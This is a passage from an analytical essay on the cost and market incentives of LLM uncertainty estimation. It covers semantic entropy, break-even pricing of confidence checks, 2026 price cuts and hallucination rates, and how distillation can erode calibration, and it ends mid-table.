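The best-known sampling-based estimate is semantic entropy, which McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, describe in three steps:

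1. Generate several answers to the same question.
2. Put answers that mean the same thing into one group. Two answers belong together if each implies the other.
3. Calculate how widely the answers are spread across the groups.

If *p* is the share of answers in a group, the formula is:

semantic entropy = −(sum over groups of *p* × ln *p*)

Suppose the insurer asks its assistant ten times for the deductible on a flood claim. The assistant answers $500 seven times, $1,000 twice and $250 once. The entropy of these answers is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers matched and 2.30 if all ten differed. The insurer would use questions with known answers to pick a cut-off, and withhold the assistant's answer whenever the entropy was above it.

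Researchers usually generate between 5 and 20 answers, and McCabe and colleagues treat ten as typical. A sample that small can miss answers the model gives only occasionally, so the formula tends to understate uncertainty. McCabe's team corrects for this with a method ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't seen. The simplest version divides the number of groups by the share of answers that aren't the only one in their group. For the deductible, that gives 3 ÷ 0.9 = 3.3 different answers. In the team's tests, estimates of the number of different answers flagged errors at least as well as many methods that are more complicated.

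The result also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* that the usual fixed settings produce poorly calibrated estimates. Tuning the temperature once, on questions with known answers, improved both calibration and the ranking of right answers above wrong ones, at no extra cost per query.

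### What the extra computation buys

Hager et al. and Phillips et al. each compared cheap methods with repeated sampling. The first column of AUROC figures below gives the range over four tests (two models on two sets of questions). The second gives averages across several models, first for TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and then for MMLU, which needs more reasoning. The columns come from different experiments, so figures are comparable only within a column.

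| Method | Answers generated per query | Main one-off cost | AUROC, Hager and colleagues | AUROC, Phillips and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 1 | Small | 0.53–0.64 | – |
| Stated confidence | 1 | None | 0.54–0.59 | – |
| Probe trained on an answer key | 1 | Marked answers | – | 0.77 / 0.68 |
| Probe trained on semantic entropy | 1 | Sampled answers | – | 0.76 / 0.63 |
| Semantic self-distillation | 1 | 128,000 sampled answers | – | 0.71 / 0.62 |
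| Confidence trained into the model | 1 | 2 million sampled answers | 0.63–0.78 | – |
| Grouping sampled answers by meaning | 20 or 32 | None | 0.60–0.67 | 0.80 / 0.66 |

Repeated sampling was the best method only on TriviaQA. A probe beat it on MMLU, and the trained-in estimate beat it in all four of Hager and colleagues' tests. Zhu and colleagues also found no consistent advantage for sampling, even though it used about ten times as many tokens. With Qwen3.5-4B, semantic entropy scored slightly higher than their logit method on news questions (0.761 vs. 0.750) but much lower on medical records (0.667 vs. 0.770).

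The trained-in estimate did lower the share of questions the models answered correctly, by 1 to 8 percentage points compared with merely asking the same models for a confidence figure. Nearly all of these results come from small open models answering short questions, so the ranking could be different for the largest commercial models.

Even so, the results count against the first premise. A developer can supply a useful confidence estimate with almost no extra computation per query, and that estimate is often as good as one from repeated sampling. Running cost is therefore a poor explanation for why a seller would leave self-assessment out.

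### A bill at autumn 2026 prices

Repeated sampling is still the method most buyers can set up for themselves, because it needs neither training nor access to the model's internals. Its cost depends mainly on the model. OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna. CloudZero, a company that sells software for tracking cloud spending, gives the prices of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as $4 and $20. For a query with 500 input tokens and 300 output tokens, one Luna answer costs:

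500 × $0.10/1,000,000 + 300 × $0.50/1,000,000 = $0.0002

| What the buyer orders | Cost per query | Cost of a million queries |
|---|---|---|
| One GPT-6 Luna answer | $0.0002 | $200 |
| The same with ten further samples, repeated input at the cached rate | $0.0018 | $1,750 |
| The same with ten further samples, repeated input at the full rate | $0.0022 | $2,200 |
| One Claude Opus 5.5 answer | $0.008 | $8,000 |

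Under the cached rate, OpenAI charges 90% less for Luna input that it has recently processed. Sampling makes the Luna bill about 9 or 11 times as large, depending on whether this discount applies. The buyer still pays about a quarter of the price of a single Opus answer.

Grouping the eleven answers also costs money. Comparing every pair with Luna would take 55 calls of at least 600 input tokens each and cost $0.0033, more than the samples themselves. Putting all the answers into one prompt would take about 3,300 tokens and cost $0.0003. Pairwise comparison can therefore more than double the bill. A seller that charges by the token also earns money on every sample, including those the query didn't need.

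### Prices for error, delay and abstention

Whether a fraction of a cent is worth paying depends on what a mistake costs. Zellinger and Thomson express everything in dollars, so that a buyer can compare a cheap model that makes many mistakes with an expensive one that makes few. The cost of a query is:

computation + (price of delay × seconds taken) + price of error, if the answer is wrong + price of abstention, if there is no answer

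The price of each problem, such as an error or a delay, is the most that the buyer would pay to avoid it, and the best system has the lowest average total. A hospital that uses a model to take medical notes might price an error above $100 and delay at $1 a minute. An online shop might lose only $1 per search error, but slow pages would drive customers away.

They also show how to estimate the price of an error, using wrong diagnoses as an example. A malpractice suit costs about $500,000, and a doctor faces about one suit per 100,000 diagnoses. Two-thirds of suits follow a genuine error, and about one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. The chance that an error leads to a suit is therefore (2/3 × 1/100,000) ÷ (1/100), or 1 in 1,500, so an error costs the doctor $333 on average. This figure leaves out harm to patients who never sue, so a buyer who uses it will buy too little protection for them.

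Zellinger and Thomson ran six models on 500 of the hardest questions from MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, to find out when the expensive option is the better choice. They compared reasoning models with cheaper non-reasoning ones, and a single large model with a cascade in which a cheaper model answered first. Their paper gives different figures in two places, and the table shows both.

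| More expensive option | Price of delay | Wins once an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | None | $0.01 (abstract) or $0.20 (results) |
| Reasoning model | Up to $5 a minute | $10 |
| Reasoning model | $10 a minute | $10 (introduction) or $100 (results) |
| Large model without a cascade | None | $0.10 |
| Large model without a cascade | $0.50 a minute | $10 |
| Large model without a cascade | $10 a minute | $1,000 |

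Even the higher figure of $0.20 is small. A failed task that takes a worker five minutes to redo costs more than that at any wage above $2.40 an hour. Zellinger and Thomson conclude that businesses automating meaningful work should usually buy the most powerful model available. The models and prices date from 2025 and the questions were all mathematics, so a buyer should reuse the method but not the thresholds.

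The exception was the cascade in which Llama 3.1 405B answered first. It beat the large model alone in most scenarios, even with errors priced as high as $10,000. Llama's own answers were comparatively poor, but it was unusually good at judging which of them were wrong, so it passed the right queries to the large model. Better self-assessment was therefore worth money here even in a model with worse answers. Llama also marked all the models' answers in the experiment, which may have inflated its results a little.

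### When a check pays for itself

The price of abstention matters most for a check that withholds doubtful answers, but Zellinger and Thomson's experiments don't vary it. Suppose the insurer's assistant runs on Luna and gets 10% of its answers wrong. A check based on ten further samples catches 60% of the errors but also flags 5% of the right answers. Each flagged query goes to a member of staff, which costs $0.50.

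Out of 100 queries, the check stops 6 wrong answers and 4.5 right ones. The insurer pays $5.41 in total, of which $5.25 is for staff (10.5 × $0.50) and about $0.16 is for the extra samples. The check therefore pays for itself if an error costs more than $5.41 ÷ 6, or about $0.90. The extra samples account for less than 3 cents of that.

The general formula uses *e* for the error rate, *c* for the share of errors caught, *f* for the share of right answers wrongly flagged, *A* for the price of abstention and *k* for the extra computation per query:

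break-even price of error = *A* × [1 + (1 − *e*)*f* ÷ (*ec*)] + *k* ÷ (*ec*)

The 5% false-alarm rate in this example is optimistic. On GPT-5 mini, I-CALM caught 64% of errors but withheld 19% of right answers, which would raise the break-even price to about $1.86. The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues ran on GPT-5 caught about 68% of errors and withheld 14% of right answers, which would put the break-even price at about $1.45. Both tests used hard questions that the models often got wrong, so a check might raise fewer false alarms on routine queries.

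A more accurate model makes the check harder to justify. If only 1% of answers are wrong, the same check stops about eight right answers for every wrong one, and the break-even price rises to about $4.90.

The cost of computation matters much more if the insurer samples an expensive model. Ten further Opus 5.5 answers cost $0.08 at full rates, which raises the break-even price by $1.33, to about $2.21. So Xing's cost argument has some force for repeated sampling of expensive models, but almost none for cheap ones.

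The insurer could also send flagged queries to Opus instead of its staff. For 100 queries, Luna with its samples and 10.5 Opus answers would cost about $0.26, compared with $0.80 for sending everything to Opus. But the check misses four of Luna's errors. If Opus got two of those right and made no new mistakes on the other queries, sending everything to Opus would be cheaper overall once an error cost more than about $0.27, which is why the thresholds for cascades can be so low.

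### Where the arithmetic changes

The calculation treats each answer separately, which doesn't work for agents, models that carry out a task in many steps. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, and at each one it is right 99% of the time and reports 99% confidence. If its errors are independent, 61% of runs will be free of errors. If they all fall in the same 1% of runs, 99% will be. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated at every step in both cases, but is little help in predicting whether the whole run will succeed.

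In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. The agents also became overconfident late in a run, but averaging over all steps hid this.

False alarms also accumulate. If a check wrongly flags 5% of good steps and the alarms are independent, it would interrupt 92% of flawless 50-step runs. Sampling each step ten more times to see whether the agent would do the same thing again would add 500 generations to a run, and the agent can't safely repeat a step such as sending an email or making a payment.

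Delay adds a cost to every query, whether or not the check finds anything. A host can generate the samples at the same time, but the user still must wait while it compares them. In the insurer's case, one extra second per query would add $0.14 to the break-even price if the user's time is worth $30 an hour, and $2.78 if it is worth $600. A probe that runs before the model starts writing avoids nearly all of this delay.

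Repeated sampling also misses any error the model makes every time. If the assistant learned an old deductible from outdated documents, all ten samples may give the same wrong figure, giving a semantic entropy of 0. If half of the errors the insurer's check used to catch were of this kind, it would catch only 30% of all errors, and the break-even price would rise from $0.90 to about $1.30. A probe trained to predict semantic entropy has the same weakness, but one trained on an answer key can learn to flag some of these errors.

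## Judging what price competition rewards

Running cost is a poor reason to leave out self-assessment, so any pressure to drop it must come from how customers pay and which qualities they notice and like.

### How sellers charge for answers

Businesses that connect their own software to a model usually pay by the token, at one rate for input and a higher one for output. Resending text that the seller has recently processed and cached costs much less. Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes OpenAI as charging 25% more than the ordinary input rate to store text in the cache for its GPT-5.6 models, and 90% less than that ordinary rate to read it back.

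The price of cached input matters most for agents, which resend the whole conversation at every step. Suppose a coding agent running on GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI's mid-priced model, sends 100,000 cached tokens and 1,000 new ones and gets 1,000 back. At $0.20, $2 and $10 per million tokens, the cached input costs 2 cents, the new input 0.2 cents and the output 1 cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) puts cached input at 96–99% of coding agents' token costs. In this example, it makes up 98% of the tokens but only 62% of the cost.

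A low cached rate also makes it cheap to ask a model how likely its work is to be right. For GPT-6 Sol, this costs about 2 cents with the conversation in the cache, compared with 20 cents at the full input rate.

A seller earns money on every token a check uses under metered billing, but under a flat monthly fee the check only adds cost. If a subscriber pays $20 a month and asks 1,000 short questions, sampling ten more answers to each question would cost $1.55 to $2 at list prices on GPT-6 Luna and $80 on Claude Opus 5.5. Although the seller's own cost is lower by whatever margin it earns, the flat fee could plausibly cover repeated sampling on Luna but not on Opus.

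Abstaining has the opposite effect from checking. If Luna replies "I don't know" in 10 tokens instead of answering in 300, a metered customer pays only about a quarter as much, while a flat-fee seller saves computing. A metered seller therefore gains from checking and loses a little from declining, and the reverse is true for a flat-fee seller.

Many subscriptions fall between the two because they come with a usage allowance. When OpenAI cut two of its prices in July 2026, it kept subscription fees and allowances the same but counted use of the cheaper models at a lower rate, according to its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* (2026). A check on such a plan uses up some of the customer's allowance. Free users have no such limit on text chats with Luna, OpenAI's cheapest model, but only paying users get Sol, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*.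 The Decoder found an obvious difference in quality but said many people miss it because they assume all versions of ChatGPT are the same.

A seller that charges by the token can add only so many checks to its answers, because buyers also compare the cost of a finished task. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that Astra, OpenAI's top model, cost about as much as GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks. Astra's price per token was two and a half times as high, but it used a third of the tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises that the November models do better work with fewer output tokens. In this kind of comparison, tokens used for checking look like waste unless the buyer also measures the errors they prevent.

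Some sellers leave the choice to the buyer. Claude Opus 5 came with a setting for low, medium or high effort. *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (Forlini, 2026) connects this setting with business customers' worries about large bills. OpenAI sells speed separately, charging double for answers from GPT-5.6 Sol that arrive up to 2.5 times as fast. Buyers can check the speed by timing the answers, which makes speed much easier to sell than calibration.

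Economists and computer scientists have begun to model these incentives. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, study a seller whose customers differ in how much errors hurt them. The seller does best by offering a menu of versions at different prices, much as real companies do. Customers will choose the right version only if they know how reliable each one is. Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) show in *Test-Time Compute Games* that sellers paid for computation have a reason to use more of it even when it barely improves the answer. This is almost the opposite of Xing's worry that sellers will use too little. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, note that payment per token also rewards a seller for quietly using a cheaper model, since the buyer pays the same for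 the text. They propose tying payment to an automated quality score instead.

### The price cuts of June to November 2026

Prices fell quickly in the second half of 2026, which makes it a useful period for testing the market claim. The table shows the main changes at OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the dates come from Woolf's timeline, and the terms of the August promotion come from *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum.

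| Date | Company | Change | Price per million input / output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | OpenAI | Announced GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna | Sol $5 / $30, Luna $1 / $6 |
| 30 July | OpenAI | Cut Luna by 80% | $0.20 / $1.20 |
| 10 August | Anthropic | Made Claude Sonnet 5's introductory price permanent | $2 / $10 |
| 21 August | OpenAI | Discounted GPT-5.6 Sol until at least 21 November | $4 / $20 |
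| 1 September | Anthropic | Released Claude Fable 5.1, with cached input at $0.25 instead of $1 | $10 / $50, unchanged |
| 22 September | OpenAI | Released GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Sol $2 / $10, Luna $0.10 / $0.50 |
| 22 September | Anthropic | Released Claude Opus 5.5 to follow Opus 5, which cost $5 / $25 | $4 / $20 |
| 29 September | OpenAI | Released GPT-6.1 Sol, with cached input at $0.10 instead of $0.20 | $2 / $10, unchanged |
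| 17 November | OpenAI | Released GPT-6.2 Astra to follow GPT-6 Astra, which cost $10 / $50 | $8 / $40 |

Luna's input price fell by 90% in under three months and its output price by 92%. An OpenAI spokesperson said the September prices were permanent (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), published the same day, puts typical savings at 40%, which is more than the 20% cut in token rates because the model also finishes tasks with fewer tokens (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). By November, Anthropic's best public model cost the same as OpenAI's. Claude Fable 5.2 also cost $8 and $40, a fifth less than its predecessor (Willison, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol*).

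Both companies said they were passing on efficiency gains. OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20% and increase the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%. If these were separate gains and both applied in full to Luna, the cost of serving Luna would fall to about 70% of its former level (0.8 ÷ 1.15), but its price fell to 20% of its former level. OpenAI also credits years of earlier improvements, which could account for part of the gap, but much of it probably came out of OpenAI's profit margin.

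Competition would explain that. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions pressure from cheap Chinese models that anyone can download. Woolf points to OpenAI's own chart, on which Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro without the price cut. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by September Ara Kharazian, an economist at the finance software company Ramp, was calling it a price war that was making it harder for both companies to profit.

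Some prices rose, though. DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output in April. Franzen's comparison of rivals' prices in September lists its successor, V4.1 Flash, at $0.15 and $0.60 off-peak, and twice that at busy times. V4.1 Flash still became the most used model on OpenRouter that month, after a 172% jump in a week, according to *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026).

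### Why quality that buyers can't see may disappear

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) gives the classic explanation of how competition can drive out good products. Suppose half of all used cars are sound and half are lemons. A sound car is worth $8,000 to its owner and $10,000 to a buyer, while a lemon is worth $3,000 to its owner and $4,000 to a buyer. Both sides could gain from the sale of any car. But a buyer who can't tell the two apart will offer at most the average value, $7,000, and owners of sound cars won't sell for that. Buyers then realise that only lemons are left and offer at most $4,000.

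The owner of a used car can't do much about its quality, but a developer decides how much self-assessment to train into a model. In the AI version of the problem, a developer who could supply quality doesn't, because buyers won't pay extra for something they can't detect.

A car buyer finds out within a few months whether the car is good. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Michael Darby and Edi Karni, 1973) describes qualities that buyers can't judge even after use, or can judge only at considerable expense. For example, a patient whose appendix is removed recovers either way and can't tell whether it was diseased. Economists now call goods with such qualities credence goods, because the buyer has to take the seller's word.

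Users can easily check some of what language models produce. A programmer who asks for code that sorts a list can run it to see whether it works. But a policyholder who asks whether their insurance covers flood damage may not find out whether the answer was right until after a flood, and someone who asks about a historical date may never check it.

Calibration is harder to judge than any single answer, because one mistake doesn't show that a model is poorly calibrated. Suppose a buyer wants to know whether the answers a model gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time or only 80%, and accepts the model if at least nine of ten checked answers are right. The buyer will reject a well-calibrated model 26% of the time and accept an overconfident one 38% of the time. With 100 checked answers and a pass mark of 86, those error rates fall to 7% and 8%. A business can check 100 answers in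 an afternoon, but hardly any households will.

### Two sellers, with and without self-assessment

Two hypothetical models would each get 900 of every 1,000 questions right if they answered them all. One, called Plain, does answer them all. The other, called Careful, runs a check that withholds 60 of its 100 wrong answers and, by mistake, 45 of its right ones. Each wrong answer given costs the buyer $2, and each answer withheld costs $0.50.

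| Per 1,000 questions | Plain | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's cost | $1.00 | $1.20 |
| Wrong answers given | 100 | 40 |
| Questions declined | 0 | 105 |
| Buyer's loss from wrong answers | $200 | $80 |
| Buyer's loss from abstentions | $0 | $52.50 |
| Buyer's total loss | $200 | $132.50 |

Careful saves the buyer $67.50 compared with Plain and costs its seller 20 cents more. If buyers can tell the two apart, they will pay the difference, and Careful's seller could charge many times its cost. Otherwise, they will compare $1.00 with $1.20 and choose Plain.

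Real buyers notice every abstention and some of the errors. If they notice one error in ten, Plain appears to cost them $20 and Careful $8 + $52.50 = $60.50, so they would reject Careful even at the same price. For Careful to look better, they would have to notice at least 44% of the errors, since 200 × 0.44 is about equal to 80 × 0.44 + 52.50. Xing's argument depends on this combination of visible abstentions and mostly unnoticed errors, which does more damage than the 20 cents.

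If some buyers can measure the difference, the result depends on how the seller supplies self-assessment. When it adds a cost to every query, Careful's seller can charge informed buyers $1.20 while everyone else buys Plain, which is the divided market Xing predicted. But when a developer trains self-assessment into a model once, extra copies cost nothing. A hospital or bank that insists on self-assessment then pays for the improvement, and households that use the same model get it too, though free ChatGPT users may not, because they get Luna.

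### Whether reputation is enough

Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler gave the standard reply to this pessimism in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). A seller who expects customers to come back may earn more by staying honest if the price includes a premium above cost and customers leave for good once they discover bad quality.

Let *m* be the monthly premium, *S* the monthly saving from leaving out the quality, *r* the monthly interest rate and *d* the chance each month that customers find out. (Klein and Leffler assume that they find out after one period, so *d* is 1.) Up to a common factor, an honest seller's future income is worth *m* ÷ *r* and a cheat's is worth (*m* + *S*) ÷ (*r* + *d*). Honesty pays if the first is at least as large, which simplifies to:

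*m* ≥ (*r* ÷ *d*) × *S*

If interest is 1% a month and customers take a year on average to notice that Careful's seller has dropped the check, a saving of 20 cents per 1,000 questions requires a premium of only 0.01 × 12 × $0.20, or 2.4 cents. If they took ten years, the premium would be 24 cents. Reputation can therefore protect self-assessment that is cheap to supply, even when buyers are slow to notice its absence. It protects expensive self-assessment much less. If the check were ten further samples, each costing $1 per 1,000 questions, and customers took a year on average to notice, the premium would be $1.20, more than the price of Plain.

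The formula fails as *d* approaches zero, because no premium is large enough if customers never find out. Darby and Karni described this case, and when Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter set up credence-good markets in the laboratory, liability helped far more than reputation. The saving *S* may also be much larger than the computing bill, because if customers dislike being told "I don't know", a seller who stops saying it attracts more customers in addition to spending less on computing.

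A price war makes it harder to earn any premium. Woolf describes language models as close to a commodity, since developers can switch by changing one setting and struggle to tell new models apart except by feel. Easy switching would also help honest sellers if customers could identify them, because customers could then quickly leave dishonest ones.

### Whether users prefer confident answers

*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested how people react when an AI expresses doubt. In the study, 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from an invented AI search engine. When the engine's answers opened with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", people trusted it less and agreed with it less often. They also got more questions right, because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker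 effect that was not statistically significant.

So the expressions of doubt made the product more useful but less trusted, which fits the example of Plain and Careful uncomfortably well. But participants weren't choosing which service to pay for, and expressions of doubt are supposed to lower trust in the answers that contain them.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that people overestimate how accurate a model's answers are. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's own confidence, people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that users can benefit from wording that reflects a model's confidence, whether or not they would ask for it.

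People's preference for confident answers may do the most harm before a model goes on sale. Developers train models partly on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined data of this kind and found that raters were biased against texts that expressed uncertainty. A company that trains on such ratings teaches its models to sound sure, whether they are expensive or cheap. The bias is therefore a reason to expect overconfidence in general, but not a reason to expect low prices to make it worse.

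The central step in Xing's argument is that customers leave a service because it declines to answer, and none of these studies shows that. A company could test it by making the same model decline more often for a random group of subscribers and counting cancellations.

### Whether models guessed more as prices fell

Successive versions of OpenAI's Sol line guessed less as their prices fell, the opposite of what we should see if price competition drives out self-assessment. The figures below come from Artificial Analysis' tests at maximum effort, including those in its *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Cost per task is the average cost of a task in the firm's Intelligence Index.

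| Model | Price per million input / output tokens | Cost per task | Hallucination rate | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $20 | $1.99 | 92% | Before October |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $1.05 | 60% | Before October |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.72 | 54% | Before October |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | – | 55% | 1.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $3.26 | 51% | Before October |
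| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | – | 59% | 1.1 |

Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, cost per task fell by 64%, while the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 54%.

More frequent refusals alone don't explain the change from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol. Accuracy rose by 8 percentage points, while the share of the remaining questions that got a wrong answer fell from 60% to 54%. If GPT-6 Sol got a share *a* of all questions right, wrong answers fell from about 0.60 × (1 − *a*) to 0.54 × (0.92 − *a*), a drop of 0.06 × (1 − *a*) + 0.043. GPT-6.1 Sol therefore gave wrong answers to at least 4 fewer questions in every 100, whatever the starting accuracy. These figures don't show whether it also became better at ranking its own answers from doubtful to safe.

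Astra gives some support to the other side. Its price fell by 20% in November, and its hallucination rate rose from 51% to 59%. But the two rates come from different versions of the test, so the new questions may explain some or all of the rise. Sol's rate rose by only one point between the same two versions, which is weak evidence that Astra became more likely to guess, although Sol was also a new model by then.

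DeepSeek's Flash line appears not to have made progress like Sol's. Falling prices can't explain this, because Flash's output price at least doubled between April and September.

OpenAI cut Luna's prices the most, but the evidence on Luna is thinner. OpenAI tests factual accuracy on real conversations in which users had flagged a mistake. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026) reports that in the company's testing, GPT-6 Sol made about half as many mistakes as its predecessor, and Luna at higher effort matched GPT-5.6 Sol at about a hundredth of the cost. But GPT-5.6 Sol was the model with the 92% hallucination rate, so matching its accuracy doesn't show that Luna will decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. OpenAI also drew the test from mistakes that users noticed, so it doesn't directly address the market claim, which is about mistakes that go unnoticed.

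### Other explanations for the fall

OpenAI's training methods explain the Sol figures better than its prices do. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says OpenAI trained both models with methods similar to Astra's and lists factuality among the advances they share. The hallucination rate fell by 41 points from GPT-5.6 Sol to the more expensive GPT-6 Astra and by 32 points to the cheaper GPT-6 Sol, so the new generation mattered much more than the price.

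This also shows how work done for an expensive model can improve a cheap one. OpenAI had a reason to improve Astra for customers with difficult and costly projects, and could then reuse the methods in Sol at little extra expense. As in the two-seller example, this kind of self-assessment has a one-off cost, and competition gives sellers no obvious reason to remove it.

Benchmarks may have pushed in the same direction. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists AA-Omniscience among the nine tests in the firm's Intelligence Index. If the score for avoiding hallucinations, which makes up 5% of the index, falls in proportion to the hallucination rate, cutting GPT-6.2 Sol's rate from 55% to 4% would add about 2.5 points to its index score of 57, other things being equal. That would put it just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, which scores 59. A company that cares about its rank has some reason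 to train its models to admit when they don't know an answer. This is still competition, but on a quality that a tester has made visible, which weakens the premise that buyers can't see the difference.

Efficiency gains help explain why the price cuts did no visible harm. A seller who can run the same model for less, or accept a smaller margin, can cut its price without making the model worse. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 needs less computing to serve than Opus 5. Such savings can't continue indefinitely, and a seller with no margin left might behave differently. The evidence counts strongly against the claim that falling prices always reduce restraint, but because it covers only about five months and one company's models, it is weak evidence that they never do.

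### Whether Google is competing on self-assessment

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026) reports that Google planned to raise the introductory price of Gemini 4 Argon, the strong model with a 4% hallucination rate, to $4 for input and $20 for output on 1 December 2026. The new price would match Opus 5.5's and be half of GPT-6.2 Astra's. A seller can evidently offer a capable model that rarely hallucinates without charging the highest price.

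It is less clear that Google sells Argon on its self-assessment. A company competing on self-assessment would probably advertise it and win the customers for whom errors are expensive, or charge them more. Argon's planned price is no higher than Opus 5.5's. The introductory discount could be meant to build Argon's reputation, since a seller gains from getting customers to try a product whose quality they can't see beforehand. But Anthropic also launched Sonnet 5 with an introductory price, and Google was discounting its cheaper Flash models until the end of the year, so Argon's discount probably reflects the price war more than an effort to build reputation.

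Rivals haven't matched Argon's low guessing rate so far. Argon was on sale by mid-October, and the models OpenAI released a month later still guessed on more than half of the questions they couldn't answer correctly. But a month is too short to retrain a large model in response. If Google gains business customers over the next year and other companies' guessing rates fall towards 4%, that will be good evidence that buyers reward models that guess less. If Google lets its own rate rise to answer more questions, that will suggest buyers don't.

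## Checking what distillation and compression remove

A developer can unintentionally remove a model's ability to assess itself when making a cheaper version. Developers usually check the new version's accuracy score, which can stay the same even if the model's confidence is no longer higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

### Three ways to train a cheaper model

In distillation, the capable model is the teacher and the cheaper one is the student. The student can learn from the teacher's probabilities, its written answers, or its corrections to the student's own attempts.

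Suppose the question is whether a policy covers water from an overflowing drain, and the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 55% and "no" 45%. A student that copies the probabilities is trained to reduce this quantity, where *s* is the probability it gives to "yes":

−(0.55 × ln *s* + 0.45 × ln(1 − *s*))

The minimum is at *s* = 0.55, so the student learns the teacher's uncertainty along with its answer. Brown and Russell (2026) note in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* that probabilities also show a student which wrong answers are plausible. But the teacher's probabilities can omit information in its activations. A probe that read one teacher's activations got 52% of a set of algebra problems right, while the teacher itself got 45%.

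If the student is trained only on the teacher's preferred answer, "yes", the quantity becomes −ln *s*, which keeps falling until *s* reaches 1. The student learns to be certain of an answer to which the teacher gave a probability of only about 0.55. A developer could avoid this by sampling many answers to each question, since about 45 in 100 would be "no". But that costs more, and keeping only the best answers would remove the uncertainty again. A company that distills a rival's model may have only written answers to train on, because many commercial models don't provide their probabilities.

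In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer, and the teacher calculates how likely it was to write each token itself. Training then shifts the student towards tokens the teacher rates as more likely. This lets the student learn from its own mistakes, but it can also learn to copy confidence that depends on information only the teacher had.

### When the teacher can see the answer

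*The Illusion of Certainty* (2026), by Zhang, Peng and colleagues at Salesforce, studies this problem. The teacher in its experiments is the same model as the student, with a correct solution added to its prompt. The study therefore tests a training method that developers use on small models, not the copying of a larger, more expensive model by a cheaper one.

Suppose a model gets a certain chemistry question right three times in ten. With the solution in its prompt, it is almost always right and reports a confidence of 1.0. The student answers without the solution, but training pushes it to match the teacher on every token, including the ones that state its confidence. If the student gives "0.3" a probability of 70% and "1.0" a probability of 30%, while the teacher gives them 1% and 99%, the training penalty is:

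0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.01) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.99) = 2.6

The penalty falls to zero if the student copies the teacher's 99%. It would then say "1.0" about a question it usually gets wrong.

The teacher's confidence is too high on average because developers choose hints that help. Extra information alone wouldn't cause this bias. If the hints sometimes helped and sometimes misled, the teacher's chance of being right could average out to the student's.

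Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, two small open models, on multiple-choice chemistry questions and on choosing the right software tool for a user's request. They used two existing forms of on-policy distillation. The teacher receives a demonstration from the dataset in the first form and one of the student's own successful attempts in the second.

Their correction, CaOPD (calibration-aware on-policy distillation), changes only the confidence figure. The student tries each training question eight times, a program marks the attempts, and the share it gets right replaces the confidence stated in both the student's answer and the teacher's hint. If three of the eight attempts are right, the student learns to say 0.375. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

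| Training | Chemistry: accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error | Tool use: accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 89.7% | 0.587 | 64.7% | 97.1% | 0.324 |
| Demonstrations | 49.1% | 97.2% | 0.486 | 67.6% | 99.6% | 0.321 |
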